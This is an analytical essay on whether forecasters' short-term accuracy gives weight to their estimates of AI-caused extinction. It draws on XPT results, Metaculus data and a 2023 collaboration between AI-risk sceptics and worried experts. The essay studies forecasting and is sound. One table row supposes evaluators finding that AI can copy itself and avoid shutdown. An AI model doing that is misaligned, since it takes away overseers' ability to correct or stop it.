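People who cite Metaculus or superforecasters on extinction usually rely on these forecasters' record of accuracy on questions that resolved within months or a few years. They argue that forecasting is a general skill, so people who do well on elections and wars should also do well on rarer and more distant events. On this view, the forecasters' extinction estimates deserve weight, perhaps more than those of AI experts with no such record.

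Superforecasters are roughly the top 1.5% of volunteers on forecasting tournament questions. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives a Brier score of 0.146 for their combined tournament forecasts and 0.195 for those of regular forecasters. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. But organisers write tournament questions to be specific, time-bound and easy to check, such as whether a country will enter a recession within a year.

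### Well calibrated on AI, but not well informed

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they rate at 30% happen about 30% of the time. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* found that Metaculus users came very close to this on AI questions. The community prediction had a Brier score of 0.2027, and perfectly calibrated forecasters giving the same probabilities would have expected a score of 0.2032.

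A Brier score of 0.203 on AI questions doesn't mean the forecasters knew much about AI. A calibrated forecaster who reports p expects a Brier score of p(1 − p), so she would expect about 0.203 if she answered 28% or 72% to every question. The community prediction scored 0.108 on all questions that resolved in 2021, which corresponds to answering about 12% or 88%. AI questions may simply be harder than most.

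Manifold claims to be within four percentage points of the true probability on average, but that figure covers markets on every subject, so it is little guide to accuracy on AI questions. One of its AI markets, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, had a volume of about 5 million mana and stood at 45% on 12 July 2025. Later that month AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad, an annual contest for school students, but a single market at 45% is weak evidence of skill either way.

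### Faster AI progress than forecasters expected

The XPT's participants were much further off, though they made their forecasts nearly three years before the olympiad result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
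| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

As evidence of which group better understood AI progress, the olympiad result favours the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, or about 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to 1, but this overstates the evidence. All four results depended on how quickly AI models improved, so a forecaster who misjudged that would get all four wrong.

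The AI researcher Paul Christiano applied the same logic to his olympiad bet with Yudkowsky. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he suggested that someone who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano if AI won gold, and give Christiano 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky if it didn't. Yudkowsky's forecast was 16%, so those factors imply Christiano's was about 8%. Christiano added that it would be reasonable not to update much, since neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

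Superforecasters also did poorly in an earlier test, in which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and superforecasters on the site Hypermind underestimated it most. By the second year the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were among the best calibrated. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

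The XPT's participants underestimated progress in some technologies but overestimated it in others. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts were further off on both questions, but across all 38 resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

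Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters failed to beat two rules that need no judgement, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median forecast had a slight, uncertain lead over the no-change rule but did not beat the trend rule.

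The two rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Extinction is an extreme case of this. The no-change rule puts the risk at zero, so it earns a perfect score in every year that extinction doesn't happen.

### Looking further ahead

*Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* found very little public data on forecasts made more than a year ahead, because people who forecast in public usually want quick feedback and traders don't want to lock up their capital. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only eight questions on Metaculus where the outcome could be compared with the forecast from five years earlier.

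niplav, in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, used data from Metaculus and from PredictionBook, a site where people record their predictions. On both sites, forecasts on a given question became more accurate as the answer approached. Questions with a longer range, however, weren't clearly harder than short ones. PredictionBook showed no such difference, and the Metaculus data were unclear.

That encouraging result for long-range forecasting may only reflect which questions people ask about the distant future. If many of those questions concern unlikely events, low forecasts will score well even without any insight. A forecast of 5% gets an excellent Brier score of 0.0025 whenever the event doesn't happen. Comparing early and late forecasts on the same question avoids this problem, and it shows that forecasts are less accurate when made further ahead.

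Rethink Priorities also analysed the two sites and found that users tended to overestimate the chance of YES, more so when the resolution date was further away. If extinction forecasts share that bias, they are too high. The benchmark results suggest the opposite error, because forecasters who underestimate AI's abilities may also underestimate its danger. A forecast of AI-caused extinction by 2100 could contain both errors, and no resolved question shows which is larger.

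Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, hoped to learn from past forecasts of events at least ten years away, but he found most of them too poorly made to score. One from 1964 predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. It came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, and nobody seems to have gone back to check the results of even the best-known exercises. Metaculus questions avoid these faults because they have written rules and numerical forecasts, but the ones about 2100 can't yet be used as a track record.

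The best evidence that forecasting skill persists over longer horizons comes from the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that identified the first superforecasters. According to Muehlhauser's review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, regular forecasters did about as well as chance roughly 375 days before questions closed. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance, and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Muehlhauser thought this was at least compatible with a fairly slow decline in accuracy over longer periods. The XPT's forecasts for 2100 were made 78 years ahead, about 76 times as far as 375 days.

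In an earlier study, Philip Tetlock, who later co-led the Good Judgment Project, asked experts to forecast political events up to 25 years away. He wrote that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", although Muehlhauser found the drop smaller than the claim had led him to expect. When Tetlock published the study in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year forecasts had come due.

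In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test, though with wide margins of error. If accuracy on such a test were enough to make an extinction forecast trustworthy, a model's estimate of extinction risk would deserve as much weight as a superforecaster's. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must think a trustworthy extinction forecast requires more than accuracy on such a test.

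### Did the more accurate participants worry less?

The XPT allows a direct test, because the same people forecast both the 38 resolved questions and the risks to 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk, and all the correlations were close to zero. The institute concluded that short-term accuracy is so far only limited evidence of whose long-term forecasts are most credible.

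Participants who were good at predicting events did not give lower extinction figures, which undercuts the claim that the best forecasters think the risk is low. Lower figures did come from participants with better reciprocal scores, which measure how well someone predicts other people's answers.

The test could have missed a weak relationship. With 169 participants, a true correlation of 0.15 would fail to reach significance about half the time. The accuracy scores are also noisy, because a single judgement about language models could determine a participant's answers to several questions.

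### Why waiting settles little

One might hope to find out who was right by waiting. Suppose a reader puts equal trust in the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 and the AI experts' 3%. If AI hasn't caused extinction by then, the odds shift towards the superforecasters by a factor of

(1 − 0.0038) / (1 − 0.03) ≈ 1.027.

Her trust in them should rise from 50% to 50.7%. To reach odds of 20 to 1 this way, she would have to watch 112 independent worlds all survive until 2100. If AI causes extinction, the odds shift towards the experts by a factor of almost 8, but she won't be alive to use that evidence.

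Forecasts of catastrophes short of extinction are only slightly easier to test. The median forecasts for an AI catastrophe by 2100 were 2.13% and 12%, so reaching 2100 without one would shift the odds toward the lower forecast by a factor of 1.11. For a catastrophe by 2030, the medians were 0.01% and 0.35%, and the factor would be 1.003.

The mathematics olympiad result, at 3.7 to 1, was far more informative than 75 years of survival would be, but about AI progress rather than extinction. The next XPT questions resolve in 2030 and have the same limitation. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. If he does, the result would favour the experts by 9 to 1 on how fast AI develops, but it would not show whether AGI, once built, is likely to kill everyone.

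### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

FRI looked for short-term questions that would bear on extinction more directly. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. They asked the participants to find "cruxes", events that would change their estimates of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. (Besides extinction, their definition covered a collapse lasting at least a million years.)

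The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried experts' fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six experts who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to get from politicians and the public after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between the experts and the sceptics. When the researchers asked each group for the other's best arguments, the experts gave much the same list as the sceptics did: killing everyone is hard, many things would have to go wrong, and the case for extinction risk rests on theory. The sceptics summarised the experts' case about as well.

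The table shows the median forecasts for some of the cruxes. Each risk column gives the chance of an existential catastrophe if the event happens by 2030, then the chance if it doesn't.

| Event by 2030 | Experts' probability | Experts' risk, if yes / if no | Sceptics' probability | Sceptics' risk, if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
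| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| Government requires testing before AI models are deployed | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The question in the top row, about the evaluators' finding, was the best one for bringing the two sides together. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the median pair of participants, one from each side, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%. Based on the group medians in the table, the sides would remain more than 20 points apart whichever way the question resolved.

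Part of the reason is that anyone with a very low estimate must think it unlikely to rise much. If a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1%, she can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that some discovery will raise her estimate to 1%, because that alone would put the risk above 0.1%.

The testing row shows that a clear forecasting record can be irrelevant to estimates of extinction risk. The worried experts and the sceptics were 70 percentage points apart on whether governments would require tests. A YES would favour the experts' judgement by 8 to 1, and a NO would favour the sceptics' by 4.5 to 1. Yet the median participant on each side wouldn't change their estimate of the risk. The sceptics expected more progress in AI's mathematical ability, so the experts' fear didn't come simply from higher expectations of AI in every area.

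Each side would learn most by 2030 from whether people it already respected changed their minds. For the sceptics these people were superforecasters, and for the worried experts they were alignment researchers. Each side may expect those people to have good reasons, but a large part of what could change its mind is still other people's judgement of the evidence.

Both the sceptics and the experts thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% and 88% respectively. But the experts' median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. For the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction or the loss of half the population, and the experts gave 40%. Much of their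 disagreement is therefore about timing, and the state of AI in the 2040s should be good evidence on that. It is less clear how informative the answers in 2030 will be, and the Forecasting Research Institute has left open how far they should affect anyone's trust in the forecasts for 2100.

### Compared with whom?

A forecaster with a weak record may still be the best available. AI experts have no long-range record on extinction either, and expertise doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first AI Impacts survey, cites a long-term study in which experts on politics did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. It suggests that AI experts might do better, because progress in many technologies has been regular enough to extrapolate. Their better forecasts on the four AI results in the XPT give this some support, but even the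 experts gave those results an average chance of only 24.6%.

In the forum discussion of the adversarial collaboration, one participant suggested that the worried side needs longer arguments because it is predicting a break with the past, whereas a sceptic can simply point out that nothing like this has happened before. Another replied that this was probably true but strengthened the case for deferring to the sceptics. This second participant argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if one fails to persuade smart people chosen for their predictive record, that is an extremely strong sign that it isn't good enough. The participant added that superforecasters would lose little by admitting a risk of 2% or 3%, while people who work on AI safety have a personal stake in the danger being real.

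The superforecasters underestimated advances in AI by more than the experts did, which weakens the case for deferring to them. They were also unmoved by arguments about AI in 2022, when at least the arguments about the speed of progress should have changed their minds. They may still be right that humanity is hard to kill, which is a separate judgement that the benchmarks don't test.

Karger, one of the XPT's organisers, makes a more modest case for the forecasts in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Officials who debate AI policy already assume that the risk is large enough to matter, but they rarely state what probability they assume. Publishing what experts and accurate forecasters believe gives the debate an explicit starting point, even if both groups turn out to be wrong. This defence holds up well because it doesn't require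 accuracy on short-term questions to carry over to forecasts 75 years out.

Someone who needs a single number has good reason, based on the record, to prefer either group's forecast to a guess by a member of the public, but little reason to choose one group and ignore the other. Averaging the XPT medians with four times as much weight on the superforecasters as on the AI experts gives a 0.9% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Reversing the weights gives 2.5%. The same two weightings of the final medians from the 2023 collaboration, 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the other group, give 4.1% and 16% for an existential catastrophe. Even the lower of these averages is 34 times the sceptics' own median.
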